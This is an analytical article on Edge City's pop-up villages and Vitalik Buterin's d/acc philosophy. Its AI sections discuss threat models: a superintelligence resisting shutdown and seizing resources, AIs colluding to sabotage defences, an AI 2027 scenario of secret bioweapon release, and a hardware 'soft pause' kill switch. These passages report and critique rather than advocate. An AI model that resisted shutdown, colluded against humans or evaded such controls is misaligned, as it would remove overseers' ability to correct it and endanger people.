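# Edge City and d/acc: Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism in practice

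## Edge City and the pop-up village

Edge City is a nonprofit that runs pop-up villages, temporary communities whose members live, work and hold events in one place for weeks. Janine Leger and Timour Kosters founded it after working on Zuzalu, a two-month gathering that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, convened in Montenegro in 2023. Later that year Buterin proposed d/acc, which calls for accelerating technology that is defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that people choose a technology for its direction and not only for its speed. Edge City's villages have since hosted events on d/acc, AI safety and AI governance, among many other subjects. One village, Edge Esmeralda, has taken place every year since 2024 in Healdsburg, a town of about 11,000 people in the wine country north of San Francisco.

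### Between a conference and a town

The pop-up village began as a compromise between the hacker house and the conference. Hacker houses, where programmers live together and build things, can run for years but usually hold ten or twenty people. Conferences hold thousands and end within a week. Buterin (2023), in *Why I Built Zuzalu*, describes taking "one step in both directions" by bringing together two hundred people for two months. He thought two months was long enough for people to get to know each other better, and two hundred people few enough for a handful of organizers to manage. A stay that long becomes a person's ordinary life rather than a brief interruption like a four-day trip.

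Kosters makes a more practical version of the same argument in *Case Study*, an essay on the first Edge Esmeralda. Speakers were usually still in town days or weeks after their sessions, so listeners could ask for a second session or sit beside the speaker at dinner. Kosters also thinks people network less frantically when they know they will meet again at breakfast.

Edge Esmeralda, the pop-up village in Healdsburg, is a joint project of Edge City and the software engineer Devon Zuegel. Zuegel's Esmeralda Land Company wants to build a separate, permanent neighbourhood called Esmeralda in Cloverdale, fifteen minutes away. Zuegel's model is Chautauqua, a lakeside town in New York State that fills with lectures and concerts every summer. In *On the Edge of Esmeralda*, Zuegel (2024) calls the pop-up village a prototype. Town builders wait years to learn whether a design works, so a month in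 Healdsburg was a quick way to find out what makes a good town square, or how far is too far to walk.

The town does not exist yet. *Chautauqua-like village proposed in California* (Steuteville, 2026) reports that the company has options on a 266-acre former lumber mill site, plans 605 homes there, and still needs planning approval. The company's funding is also separate from Edge City's. *Esmeralda Courts Locals as It Tries to Learn From California Forever's Mistakes* (KQED, November 2025) reported that the land company had 19 backers, whom Zuegel declined to name.

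The pop-up village, by contrast, owns almost nothing. In 2024 participants slept in Healdsburg's hotels, holiday lets and rental homes, worked in two co-working spaces, and ate together at a different restaurant most nights. In 2025, according to Edge Esmeralda's *Village Overview & Map*, the venues formed two clusters seven minutes apart by bicycle path.

### From Zuzalu to Edge City

Zuzalu ran from 25 March to 25 May 2023 on the Adriatic coast. Buterin paid for a substantial part of it, according to *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview*, an article on the longevity site Lifespan.io. A team of four had started looking for a location only that January. They chose an expensive resort in its off-season and negotiated a lower price by renting a hundred apartments at once. About a dozen people sent the first invitations, and an application form circulated among the Ethereum community, the longevity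 and biotech field, and European rationalists, a loose movement that aims to improve reasoning and has long been interested in AI risk.

The organizers planned little. They arranged a healthy breakfast, and a team of cryptographers supplied Zupass, an identity system that let residents prove they belonged to Zuzalu without revealing who they were. Any resident could also book a meeting room through a web page without asking permission. Those bookings grew into tracks, themed programmes within the larger gathering, and Edge City later built its own villages around them.

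Buterin acknowledged that Ethereum people outnumbered everyone else, that few families with children attended, and that roughly a third of the participants were already digital nomads. Subsidies let people without much money attend, but he described the guests as "still quite elite" in their social connections. He also thought the experiment had failed to show clearly what should come next.

Janine Leger and Timour Kosters founded Edge City after working on Zuzalu. Leger was "a driving force" behind both Zuzalu and ZuConnect, a follow-up gathering in Istanbul, according to *Janine Leger*, a speaker biography from the Ethereum conference Devcon. Before that, Leger led the public-goods funding work at Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software. Kosters had spent about eight years building startups and, by his own account in Devcon's *Timour Kosters*, helped organize parts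 of the 2023 Zuzalu events and came away convinced that pop-up cities could incubate communities. Network School's directory entry *Edge City* dates the organization's founding to 2024.

The founders kept the open calendar but changed much of the rest. A typical Edge City village lasts one month instead of two. The Healdsburg village also takes place in a working town, and the organizers tried to attract families. About 80 children came in 2024. The founders call Edge City a "society incubator."

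### How a village gets its programme

The organizers start with an outline. In their plan for Edge Esmeralda in 2025, they gave each week a theme:

- Protocols for Flourishing, on health, biotechnology and consciousness
- Reality Reinvented, on AI, hardware, governance and d/acc
- Environments of Tomorrow, on cities, schools and farming
- Emergent Futures, for demonstrations of what people had built

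They described these as guidelines that would shift as volunteers came forward.

Outside hosts could then propose tracks through a form open to anyone. A track could be anything from a one-day "unconference", where participants set the agenda on the spot, to a residency lasting the whole month. Hosts could hold closed sessions if they let anyone apply to join and also offered something public. The plan contains no criteria for choosing between proposals.

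*Edge Esmeralda 2025*, the organizers' review of that month (Sculti, Kosters and colleagues, 2025), lists 15 tracks. For instance, the technology company Protocol Labs ran a summit on brain-computer interfaces, and the Cosmos Institute gathered researchers and founders for a track on "truth-seeking" AI. Aleksandra Smilek and Lou de K, of the group NODES, hosted d/acc Week. The village's site, *A month-long gathering for people building a brighter future* (Edge City), listed tracks under their hosts' names.

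Residents fill in the rest by adding sessions to the shared calendar. Zuegel counted 551 sessions from 167 hosts in June 2024. The organizing team directly planned 7% of them, about 39, and she credits the other 93% to attendees. Attendees apparently include the people who ran the 25 expert-led tracks as well as the resident who offered a yoga class, so the 93% figure is a poor guide to how much of the programme came from organizations with something to promote.

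Some groups stay for the duration. In 2025 there were two residencies and a fellowship:

- Long Journey Ventures, an investment firm, helped to select 14 people working on projects from synthetic biology to AI infrastructure.
- World, a digital-identity company, brought developers to build apps with its own products and paid bounties for three of them.
- Edge City itself covered all costs for seven fellows aged 18 to 25, whose interests included AI governance.

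A track is good evidence of what its host believes and wants others to hear, but much weaker evidence of what Edge City believes, since the 2025 calendar included a transhumanism workshop, a private camp for cryptocurrency researchers and a week on metabolic health.

Still, hosts and organizers overlap more than the open form suggests. Leger co-hosted the 2025 week on consciousness. Zuegel curated that year's track on cities with a partner and, according to Edge Esmeralda's *Preview of the Environments of Tomorrow Week*, was to co-host the final week of the 2026 village. The organizers had themselves listed d/acc as a topic for the second week, and Edge City's homepage describes the founders of NODE, evidently the same group that hosted d/acc Week, as "longtime collaborators". The homepage also advertises SHIFT Grants, an Edge City programme that funds d/acc projects in fields such as biosecurity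 and cyber defence. This funding is probably better evidence of Edge City's leanings than the events it allows on its calendar.

### Attendance, prices and money

Edge Esmeralda's reported attendance fell by about a third, from 1,300 people in 2024 to more than 850 in 2025, but the two figures may not count the same thing. The 2024 figure covers everyone who came at any point in the month. Kosters writes that the village had 1,300 people "come through", about 200 of whom stayed throughout. The 2025 figure is for "residents across the month", and Sculti and colleagues do not define a resident. If the word excludes people on day passes, the village may not have shrunk. Kosters's own summary of 2024 labels all 1,300 as residents, so the organizers' usage elsewhere does not settle the question.

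The number who stayed all month is the more useful figure, since the argument for the format depends on long stays. Before the first village opened, the Healdsburg Tribune (2024) reported plans for more than 150 full-time residents. About 200 people stayed the full month, the same size as Zuzalu. So only about 15% of participants in 2024 had the full experience that the founders describe. For 2025, the organizers planned on about 250 full-time residents. Buterin has a similar worry about pop-up cities in general. In January 2026 he was a guest on Green Pill's *NN Ep:11 Let a Thousand Societies Bloom with Vitalik Buterin* (2026), a podcast episode that discusses why many of them risk drifting into "long conferences".

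For 2026, Steuteville repeats a figure of 850 people from the event's newsletter. The figure very likely does belong to that year, although it looks suspiciously like the 2025 number. The newsletter passage he quotes mentions metabolomics studies (measurements of the small molecules in a person's body), and Edge Esmeralda's *A Rare Look Inside Your Biology, with Enveda* announced such a study for 1 to 8 June 2026. Esmeralda's *Vision & Inspiration*, on the land company's website, gives a figure of "1,000+ people" every June, which fits the later years only if the company is also counting short-term visitors.

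Edge City's totals across all its villages need more caution. On its homepage, it claimed eight villages on four continents and over 12,000 participants by January 2026. Most of those people seem to date from 2024, for which Edge City reported over 9,000 participants in three villages in its tax filing, as reproduced in Impala's *Edge Institute Inc*. Edge City only "helped incubate" one of the three, an Argentine programme called Crecimiento. Subtracting the 1,300 participants in Healdsburg leaves some 7,700 for Crecimiento and a month-long village in Thailand, with no breakdown between them. The figures for single villages are therefore a better guide to how many people Edge City's own villages have reached.

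Edge Esmeralda requires an application and a ticket. In 2025 a day cost $205 on a weekday and $260 at the weekend, a full weekend cost $460, and prices went up every Monday. The organizers accepted applications for 2026 on a rolling basis, again with rising prices. Screening was not very strict, since readers of Supernuclear, the newsletter that published Kosters's essay, could skip the application. They could also get 20% off the price.

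The villages' legal entity is Edge Institute Inc, a tax-exempt nonprofit based in Austin, Texas. It spent $933,200 on pop-up villages between 16 April and 31 December 2024. A second Impala page, with a machine-written summary, lists total revenue of $1.8 million and an operating budget of $999,000 for "filing year 2025", which probably refers to the return for the same period.

The sources of the revenue are only partly known. Kosters says that tickets and partnerships cover the costs of Edge Esmeralda. Impala lists three grant-makers for 2025: the Garland E. Wood Foundation, the Edward Charles Foundation and Inflection Grants, which shares its name with a small-grants programme that Edge City runs. But the largest grant Impala records for 2024 is a little over $38,000, a small fraction of the total.

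The Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports development of Buterin's network, lists a grant for Edge City's 2025 villages among its awards for the second quarter of that year, but does not give the amount. Buterin founded Ethereum and proposed d/acc, and the foundation helped pay for the villages in the year of d/acc Week, so interest in d/acc at Edge City is not wholly independent of the circle in which the idea began.

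### The villages and the d/acc essays in order

Zuzalu took place before d/acc had a name, and all of Edge City's villages came afterwards. The dates for Thailand, Austin and South Africa come from the homepage, and those for Bhutan and Patagonia come from the announcement by Sculti and colleagues in June 2025.

- **March to May 2023:** Buterin convenes Zuzalu in Montenegro.
- **November 2023:** Buterin publishes the essay that introduces d/acc.
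- **2 to 30 June 2024:** Edge City and Zuegel hold the first Edge Esmeralda in Healdsburg.
- **10 October to 10 November 2024:** Edge City Lanna, Thailand.
- **January 2025:** Buterin publishes a second essay, taking stock of d/acc after its first year.
- **March and April 2025:** shorter gatherings at the South by Southwest festival in Austin (1 to 7 March) and in South Africa (3 to 12 April).
- **24 May to 21 June 2025:** the second Edge Esmeralda, with d/acc Week from 2 to 6 June.
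- **September to November 2025:** an eight-day expedition to Bhutan (14 to 21 September) and a four-week village in Patagonia (18 October to 15 November).
- **30 May to 27 June 2026:** the third Edge Esmeralda, on the dates in Edge City's *Edge Esmeralda 2026 Wiki*.

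## What d/acc says about dangerous technology and advanced AI

Buterin proposed d/acc six months after Zuzalu closed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in praise of technology and markets. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that delaying technology does great harm, and pointed to a century of rising life expectancy. But he argued that the pursuit of profit alone will not steer technology in the right direction.

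### The four d's

In 2023 Buterin wrote that the "d" could stand for several words. By January 2025 Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, had combined four of them:

- Defensive technology makes it easier to protect people than to attack them. It shifts the offence-defence balance towards defence.
- Decentralized technology protects people without a central authority that they have to trust.
- Democratic technology leaves decisions about what is true or good with many people instead of a small elite.
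- Differential acceleration speeds up these technologies relative to others.

Buterin thinks defence and democracy support each other. Mountains made Switzerland hard to invade, which helped it survive while leaving most power with its cantons and voters. The open Eurasian steppe favoured attackers, and he considers its governments the opposite of the Swiss ideal.

He also drew a lesson from Gitcoin, the funding platform where Leger worked. Its donors could reward useful projects but could not mark harmful ones, so Buterin proposed negative contributions that would take money away. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a leader are bad at punishing people, and that good defences reduce the need for punishment. A secure internet, for example, leaves less reason to hunt down every hacker.

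The name d/acc is a play on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that favours unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI. Buterin shares its impatience with slow drug approvals but disagrees with it about AI and weapons, since supporting military technology in general requires believing that the strongest power will reliably be in the right.

Differential technology development, an older idea from the effective altruism movement, is much closer to d/acc. It also calls for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In *My techno-optimism* Buterin calls d/acc a "re-branding" of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Because of that emphasis, he would reject a surveillance system that caught every would-be bioterrorist. Such a system might well count as protective, but its operators would hold too much power.

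### What goes wrong without each part

In January 2025 Buterin tested d/acc by dropping one part at a time.

Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralized e/acc. Spreading a technology widely may stop one group from monopolizing it. But if the technology favours attackers, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone offers them protection and takes permanent control in return. Wide distribution also does nothing to stop AI from displacing humans as a whole. Decentralized AI spreads computing, data or control among many parties, and Buterin thinks many of its enthusiasts pay too little attention to the risk of displacement.

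Buterin argues that without decentralization, the institutions meant to protect people may be the source of the danger. He gives two examples from Covid. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and government-funded research may have started the pandemic. Scientists still dispute the second example, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on an agreement to slow down gets ahead. Buterin grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but thinks such restraint cannot last forever. This is the weakest part of the test, because a few decades of restraint might be enough to prepare for advanced AI, and Buterin himself suggests a temporary pause later in the same essay.

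### Four kinds of defence and an epidemic in 2042

Buterin sorts defences by whether they protect the physical or the digital world. He divides physical defences by whether the threat is large or microscopic, and digital defences by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree about a thief who empties a digital wallet, but often not about a misleading post.

- **Physical:** satellite internet such as Starlink, which helped keep Ukraine online during the war.
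- **Biological:** air filters, which remove viruses from a room whether or not anyone knows they are there.
- **Cyber:** zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that lets people prove one fact without revealing anything else. A citizen could prove that they hold a country's passport without giving their name.
- **Information:** Community Notes, the system on X that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

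Starlink is an awkward example, because a single company controls it.

Buterin imagined how such defences might work together in an epidemic in 2042. In his scenario, monitoring of wastewater and social media has helped to stop two earlier outbreaks. This time, bettors on prediction markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. A day after scientists sequenced the virus, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary medical equipment should follow within weeks.

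Most people do nothing yet, because filters and ventilation already clean the air around them. One person with an immune condition is more careful. An AI assistant on their own device recommends venues with safe air, using readings from thousands of other people's sensors. Cryptography protects those people's privacy. Over the next two months, about 60% of the population wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Together with the filters, this brings the average number of people each patient infects below one, and the disease dies out without anyone ordering a lockdown.

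Buterin (2025) later put rough numbers on a similar set of defences in *My response to AI 2027*. He suggested that better air could cut transmission fourfold, instant detection threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles. But textbooks usually say that a measles patient infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the claim holds only towards the top of his range. The individual factors are guesses, and they assume that most people have the equipment.

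### The argument about AI

Buterin thinks d/acc would be worth pursuing even if fears about AI proved largely unfounded, but that AI makes it urgent, partly because AI is unlike earlier inventions. Printing presses and aeroplanes changed societies, but he sees AI as a new type of mind that may come to surpass humans as humans surpassed monkeys. He therefore thinks the poor record of people who feared earlier technologies is a bad guide to whether fears about AI are justified.

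A superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Whatever its goal, it would probably do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, and humans stand in the way of both. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10% on average. He calls the argument speculative but thinks it has survived enough scrutiny to deserve some worry.

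An obedient AI could also be dangerous, because its owner could use it to rule permanently. Past dictators could not watch everyone, and they needed soldiers who might refuse an order. AI could interpret surveillance of a whole population, and robot soldiers would not refuse. Opponents would have nowhere to hide and regroup.

For that reason, Buterin distrusts plans to hand advanced AI to one responsible body. In social-media polls, he asked whether people would rather see a single group monopolize AI with a ten-year head start or have it delayed by ten years for everyone. Respondents preferred the delay in all nine comparisons. The polls were small and presumably reached people who already follow Buterin, so they are weak evidence of what the public wants.

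Buterin concludes that people should build protective tools that work no matter who is in charge. This conclusion follows fairly easily for tyranny and engineered diseases, but much less easily for a superintelligent AI with its own goals. After describing his four kinds of defence, Buterin wrote that they did not yet deal with "the big elephant in the room".

### Why not many competing AIs?

One popular answer is to have many companies develop many AIs so that none dominates. Buterin doubts that this balance would last. On Ethereum, people who wanted the network to stay decentralized had to work deliberately to reduce the share run by the leading program, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%. A self-improving AI might pull ahead before anyone could respond. Even if superintelligent AIs did keep each other in check, humans might end up as their pets.

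Buterin would rather keep AI as a tool and gradually bring it closer to the human mind. At first, an artist might revise a picture together with an image generator instead of typing a request and accepting the result. Brain-computer interfaces could later shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might run their own minds on computers. Buterin thinks AI would have less opportunity to pursue plans of its own because humans would give feedback at every step. He acknowledges the danger of devices that can read from and write to people's minds, and wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development.

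Buterin still held this view in August 2025. Akolkar reported in *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead* that he criticized the industry's focus on autonomous AI and preferred systems that take more human input.

Buterin thinks the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where humans command far more capable computers, is unstable because civilizations that let the machines decide would outcompete those that insist on human control. The same pressure is a problem for merging with AI, since it could favour an AI working alone over one that has to wait for a human brain, however well connected. Merging would then protect people only if the human part kept adding something useful.

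### If superintelligence is only years away

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argue that if AI matches humans within three years and becomes superintelligent within another three, there won't be time to fit the world's buildings with air filters, secure its critical software or connect human brains to computers. The past successes that reassure Buterin, such as cleaner air and the recovering ozone layer, involved problems that people had decades to notice and fix. With a superintelligent AI, people might not get a second attempt, and the AI could search for weaknesses that defenders had missed. On this view, building good technology faster is not enough, and governments also have to slow down dangerous technology, even if powerful people object.

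Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a strong version of this position. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an agreement.

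Buterin admitted in January 2025 that his first essay had offered no specific way to slow anything down. He was wary of rules designed around current technology. California's failed bill SB-1047, for instance, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

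Buterin's first proposal was legal liability, preferably for the people who use AI. Users decide what the AI does, so the threat of a lawsuit would encourage them to choose tools that follow their intentions. Some users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable too if an AI uses it to cause a disaster, which would give owners a reason to improve security. But liability could not compensate for human extinction, and Buterin concedes that it would not reach militaries.

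### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support what he calls a soft pause, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for one or two years in an emergency. He outlines a way to build this ability into hardware.

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in every new piece of industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of them has no military ties.
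3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The same signatures work for every machine, so the signers cannot keep one country's computers running and shut down another's.

Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could start a pause by withholding its own. The signers could not easily exempt an army or a favoured company, which addresses Buterin's main worry about ordinary regulation. The all-or-nothing design also means that a pause would stop industrial AI hardware from designing vaccines or finding security flaws, just when defenders might need it most. Buterin does not discuss this drawback. The scheme covers only hardware with the chip, so it would be of little use until manufacturers had replaced most of what data centres already run.

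The design is also in tension with decentralization. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without a trusted central authority, yet here three institutions hold an off switch for most of the world's AI. They cannot choose who continues, because the switch stops everyone. That is much less power than owning the only superintelligent AI, but one institution could still threaten a shutdown to get its way.

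Enforcing the pause is another problem. The cryptocurrency site Coinlive reported that one critic called the idea naive without military force behind it. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. In saying so he concedes much of the objection, because the pause is meant to buy time for defences that could come too late without it. He also describes both liability and the pause as stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

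### Can defence win at all?

Some fields may favour attackers no matter how much time defenders have. Buterin addressed this problem in July 2025 in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI secretly infects people with biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best can install filters and sensors in buildings.

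He makes a similar argument about computer security. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would break into many systems, but once developers have such tools too, they can find the bugs before they release the software. Buterin acknowledges that most security experts are less optimistic. He also suggests that people run their own AI to warn them about scams and propaganda, so that anyone targeted by a manipulative AI would have an adviser almost as capable as it is.

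Buterin does not expect defenders to win every time. His arguments about disease do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones, for example, though he doubts such drones could win suddenly and completely. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from attacking.

All of this depends on defenders having AI nearly as capable as the attacker's, and on that AI staying loyal to them. If the best AIs worked together against humans, they could design faulty filters or leave holes in the software they checked. Buterin himself says the defences work only if the leading AI does not control local security forces, hack every defence at once or dominate what people read and hear. His argument is therefore much stronger if nobody is far ahead in AI, but in 2023 he warned that the strongest AI might pull ahead very quickly.

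### Who holds builders to the criteria?

Nobody decides what counts as d/acc. In January 2025 Buterin noted that some people use the label while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". The idea is broad enough to make this easy. The researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) described it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* as a synthesis of ideas that people often consider to be in tension. Buterin also told eight groups, from e/accs to public health advocates, how d/acc fitted their existing philosophies, which gives them little reason to change what they build.

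The criteria can be hard to apply even in good faith. A bug-finding program helps whoever runs it first, attacker or defender. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear and compares "defence" to "freedom", a word that remains useful even though people argue about its limits. That is a reasonable answer for a philosophy, but a funder or regulator still has to decide which projects qualify.

Funding is the main practical tool Buterin offers for steering technology. Balvi, a biomedical fund that began with a cryptocurrency windfall, requires its projects to be open source. Buterin has also worked on ways to fund public goods, including a scheme in which human jurors compare projects and AI models compete to extend the jurors' judgements to many more. But a funder's conditions bind only the people who want its money, and Buterin himself says the leading projects in most d/acc fields are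 proprietary. One of his best examples of steering technology, the recovery of the ozone layer, depended on an international treaty.

### Buterin's position in 2026

Buterin has continued to argue for steering AI. In a post on X that HODL FM reported in February 2026, he contrasted "choosing a positive direction" with "undifferentiated acceleration". In a podcast episode listed in Society Speaks' *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), Buterin, Dew and Pande discussed "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

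In his newest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticizes "Plan C", a strategy that Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Under this plan, safety-minded AI companies would race to build a lead, pause together when AI became truly dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it just before their rivals caught up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as a nationalist plan to win the race, because in both cases people accelerate on the belief that they are the good guys. He prefers what Alexander once called asymmetric weapons, methods such as logical argument that, unlike violence, work better for people who are in the right. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his view.

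According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin argues for wider defensive capacity, split model weights and broader access to open-weight AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and splitting them presumably means no single holder could run the model alone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also calls for cryptographic checks and international oversight.

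Open weights are probably the hardest of these to reconcile with a slowdown. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall the model, and attackers get it the same day as defenders. Buterin argued in July 2025 that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, so others need AI that at least roughly keeps up. But he also wanted superintelligence to arrive later, supported a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no exemption for militaries, and said that speeding up frontier AI isn't good just because the AI is open source.

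## d/acc events at Edge City villages

One d/acc event does not make a village a hub for d/acc, because several hundred people who live together for a month will discuss many subjects. Repeated events, returning participants, funded projects, and work that continued after the village closed would be better evidence. Continued work matters most for the defences Buterin has in mind, because air filters and secure software take years to build and install.

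It is unclear whether the first Edge Esmeralda, in June 2024, included anything on d/acc. The earliest recorded d/acc programme at a village took place in Thailand that autumn.

### Alt+’24 in Chiang Mai

Edge City Lanna took place in and around Chiang Mai. Chiang Mai Citylife's *Hundreds of tech experts arrive for a month-long Edge City Lanna* reported that more than 600 people were coming and that the Ethereum Foundation was funding the village. Edge City Lanna's *Programming Preview* listed d/acc as one of the main subjects of the last week, along with practical uses of cryptocurrency, the study of protocols, and technical work on Ethereum. A hackathon ran at the same time.

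The d/acc programme was a five-day unconference called Alt+’24, planned for 4 to 8 November. Alt+’24 (2024) gave each day a theme: vision, identity, neurotech, biodefence and alignment. The organizers left much of the timetable empty for participants to fill, which they regarded as applying d/acc's principles to the event itself. Six speakers had confirmed, including Buterin, Puja Ohlhaver of the Plurality Institute, and Tomasz Stanczak, who founded the Ethereum software company Nethermind.

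According to the agenda for the Alt+’24 opening, Buterin was to start the week with a half-hour introduction to d/acc and twenty minutes of questions. Two short talks were to follow, one on "d/acc the Swiss way" and one by Stepan Gershuni on an economy for the age of AI.

All of this comes from plans made before the event. Buterin has spent time at an Edge City village, since Edge Esmeralda (2025) quotes him as having "learned a lot" there, but he does not say which village or mention d/acc.

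A salon planned for the last afternoon challenged the way d/acc treats AI. *ubiquity/acc Salon* (2024) argues that people are stuck on building intelligent agents that they would then have to defend themselves against. It also objects that decentralization usually means many centres of power instead of none. It calls for intelligence to flow through society like water or electricity, without collecting in any distinct entity.

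If AI developed that way, it would be hard to identify the attacker, and much of Buterin's case for defence would need rethinking. But the organizers did not explain what would keep the intelligence spread out. Although electricity reaches almost everyone, a few companies still control the grid. Edge City's villages have since moved towards AI agents. In 2026, according to NS Nodes' *Nodes Digest #16*, everyone staying in Healdsburg for more than a day was to get a personal agent.

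### d/acc Discovery Day in Bangkok

The following week, Buterin helped run d/acc Discovery Day outside Edge City, at the Ethereum conference Devcon in Bangkok on 14 November 2024. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists the organizers as Buterin, Vincent Weisser, "Tim" and "Juan". Juan is presumably Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs, who was also a speaker. Anyone with a Devcon ticket could attend.

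Buterin later called it the first significant d/acc event, although he had been on the programme at Alt+'24 in Chiang Mai ten days earlier. He may have thought Alt+'24 too small or informal to count.

The day stayed close to the defences in his essays. Devcon's *Schedule changes* (2024) includes these talks:

- Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who has argued that Covid may have come from a laboratory, on the trouble with leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists
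- Tom Cirrito on open-source biological testing
- David Denkenberger and a co-speaker on resilience to global catastrophes
- Weisser on decentralized AI

Jay Baxter, who works on Community Notes at X, had also agreed to speak. Buterin opened the day with a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024). Buterin, Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado ended it with a half-hour discussion, *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Hanson and Dourado are both economists, and Hanson has long been sceptical of arguments that AI will suddenly escape human control, so disagreement on the panel was at least possible.

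Discovery Day is much easier to check than Alt+’24. Devcon keeps recordings of the talks in a public archive, and the Ethereum Foundation (2024) confirmed afterwards that a full day on d/acc took place, with talks on biodefence, decentralized AI, neurotech and "public epistemics" (how a society works out what is true).

### d/acc Week in Healdsburg

Edge City's best-documented d/acc programme is d/acc Week, held at Edge Esmeralda from 2 to 6 June 2025. Aleksandra Smilek and Lou de Kerhuelvez of NODES hosted it. Beforehand, Edge Esmeralda promised shared workspaces, philosophical salons, "speculative builds" and the launch of SHIFT Grants.

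Sculti and colleagues, who helped organize the village, reported afterwards that the week included sessions on privacy, defence and distributed infrastructure. Their two-sentence account has no list of sessions or attendance figure, and Joscha Bach is the only speaker it mentions besides the hosts.

Bach, a cognitive scientist at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, joined a salon on machine consciousness and "existential hope", the idea that people should picture very good futures as carefully as they picture catastrophes. Machine consciousness is an odd subject to represent the week. It is relevant to Buterin's view of AI as a new type of mind, but knowing whether a machine has experiences would do little to help protect people from it. The sessions on defence and infrastructure would be better evidence of what d/acc Week added to d/acc, but no details of them are public.

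Edge Esmeralda advertised its recap of the second week with "3D-printed bikes, humanoid robots, conscious AI, kids vibecoding & more". Only "conscious AI" seems to refer to d/acc Week, and it probably means Bach's salon. The bikes and robots came from another track.

d/acc Week was one of 15 tracks that month, and one of four that overlapped in the first week of June:

- **Tomorrowland**, run by Cameron Wiese's World's Fair Company, had demonstrations of hardware for energy, space, robotics and manufacturing.
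- **Roots of Progress**, led by Jason Crawford, held daily salons and writing sessions on science and industry as tools for human flourishing.
- **Governance Games**, run by a company called Butter, worked on markets that would help decide which projects to fund for Ethereum's growth.

The audience for d/acc Week was probably far smaller than the month's reported attendance, because many residents stayed for only part of the month and those in town that week had four programmes to choose from.

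Under a broader definition, d/acc accounted for more of the village's activities. Discovery Day had counted neurotech and decentralized AI as d/acc subjects, and both had their own events in Healdsburg, the Neurotech Summit and the Cybernetic Society Summit. Some of the month's experiments also fit this definition. For example, Ben James built a solar-powered data centre with batteries, which supplied computing power to projects in the village. Residents contributed hardware to it.

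Keoni Gandall's do-it-yourself biology lab is harder to classify. He set it up with home-made equipment, ran DNA tests and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make grape-flavoured bread. Cheap laboratories decentralize biotechnology and could help people detect a new disease without waiting for a government, but they could also make it easier to create one. The broad view therefore includes technologies that Buterin would want to examine before calling them defensive.

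### SHIFT Grants

SHIFT Grants could show more commitment to d/acc than a week of talks. Its *Interest Form* offered more than $200,000 in initial funding for biosecurity, cyber defence, information resilience, physical resilience, neurotech and social technology. The first four fields match Buterin's four kinds of defence, and neurotech fits his hope of bringing AI closer to the human mind. The programme's designers evidently followed his essays closely.

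The form calls d/acc "decentralized acceleration", as do Sculti and colleagues in their review. The phrase leaves out defence, which separates d/acc from a decentralized e/acc. The list of fields suggests this is only shorthand, but a fund that took the phrase literally could pay for the wrong things.

Sculti and colleagues do not say whether the launch went ahead during d/acc Week. The programme was open by 28 August 2025, when OSV's *A couple of fellowship/grant opportunities* (2025) told readers that they could apply at any time. OSV runs the O'Shaughnessy Fellowships and describes Edge City as "our friends", so this is not quite an outsider's report. It gives two sizes of grant:

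- micro grants of $5,000 to $15,000
- development grants of $20,000 to $40,000

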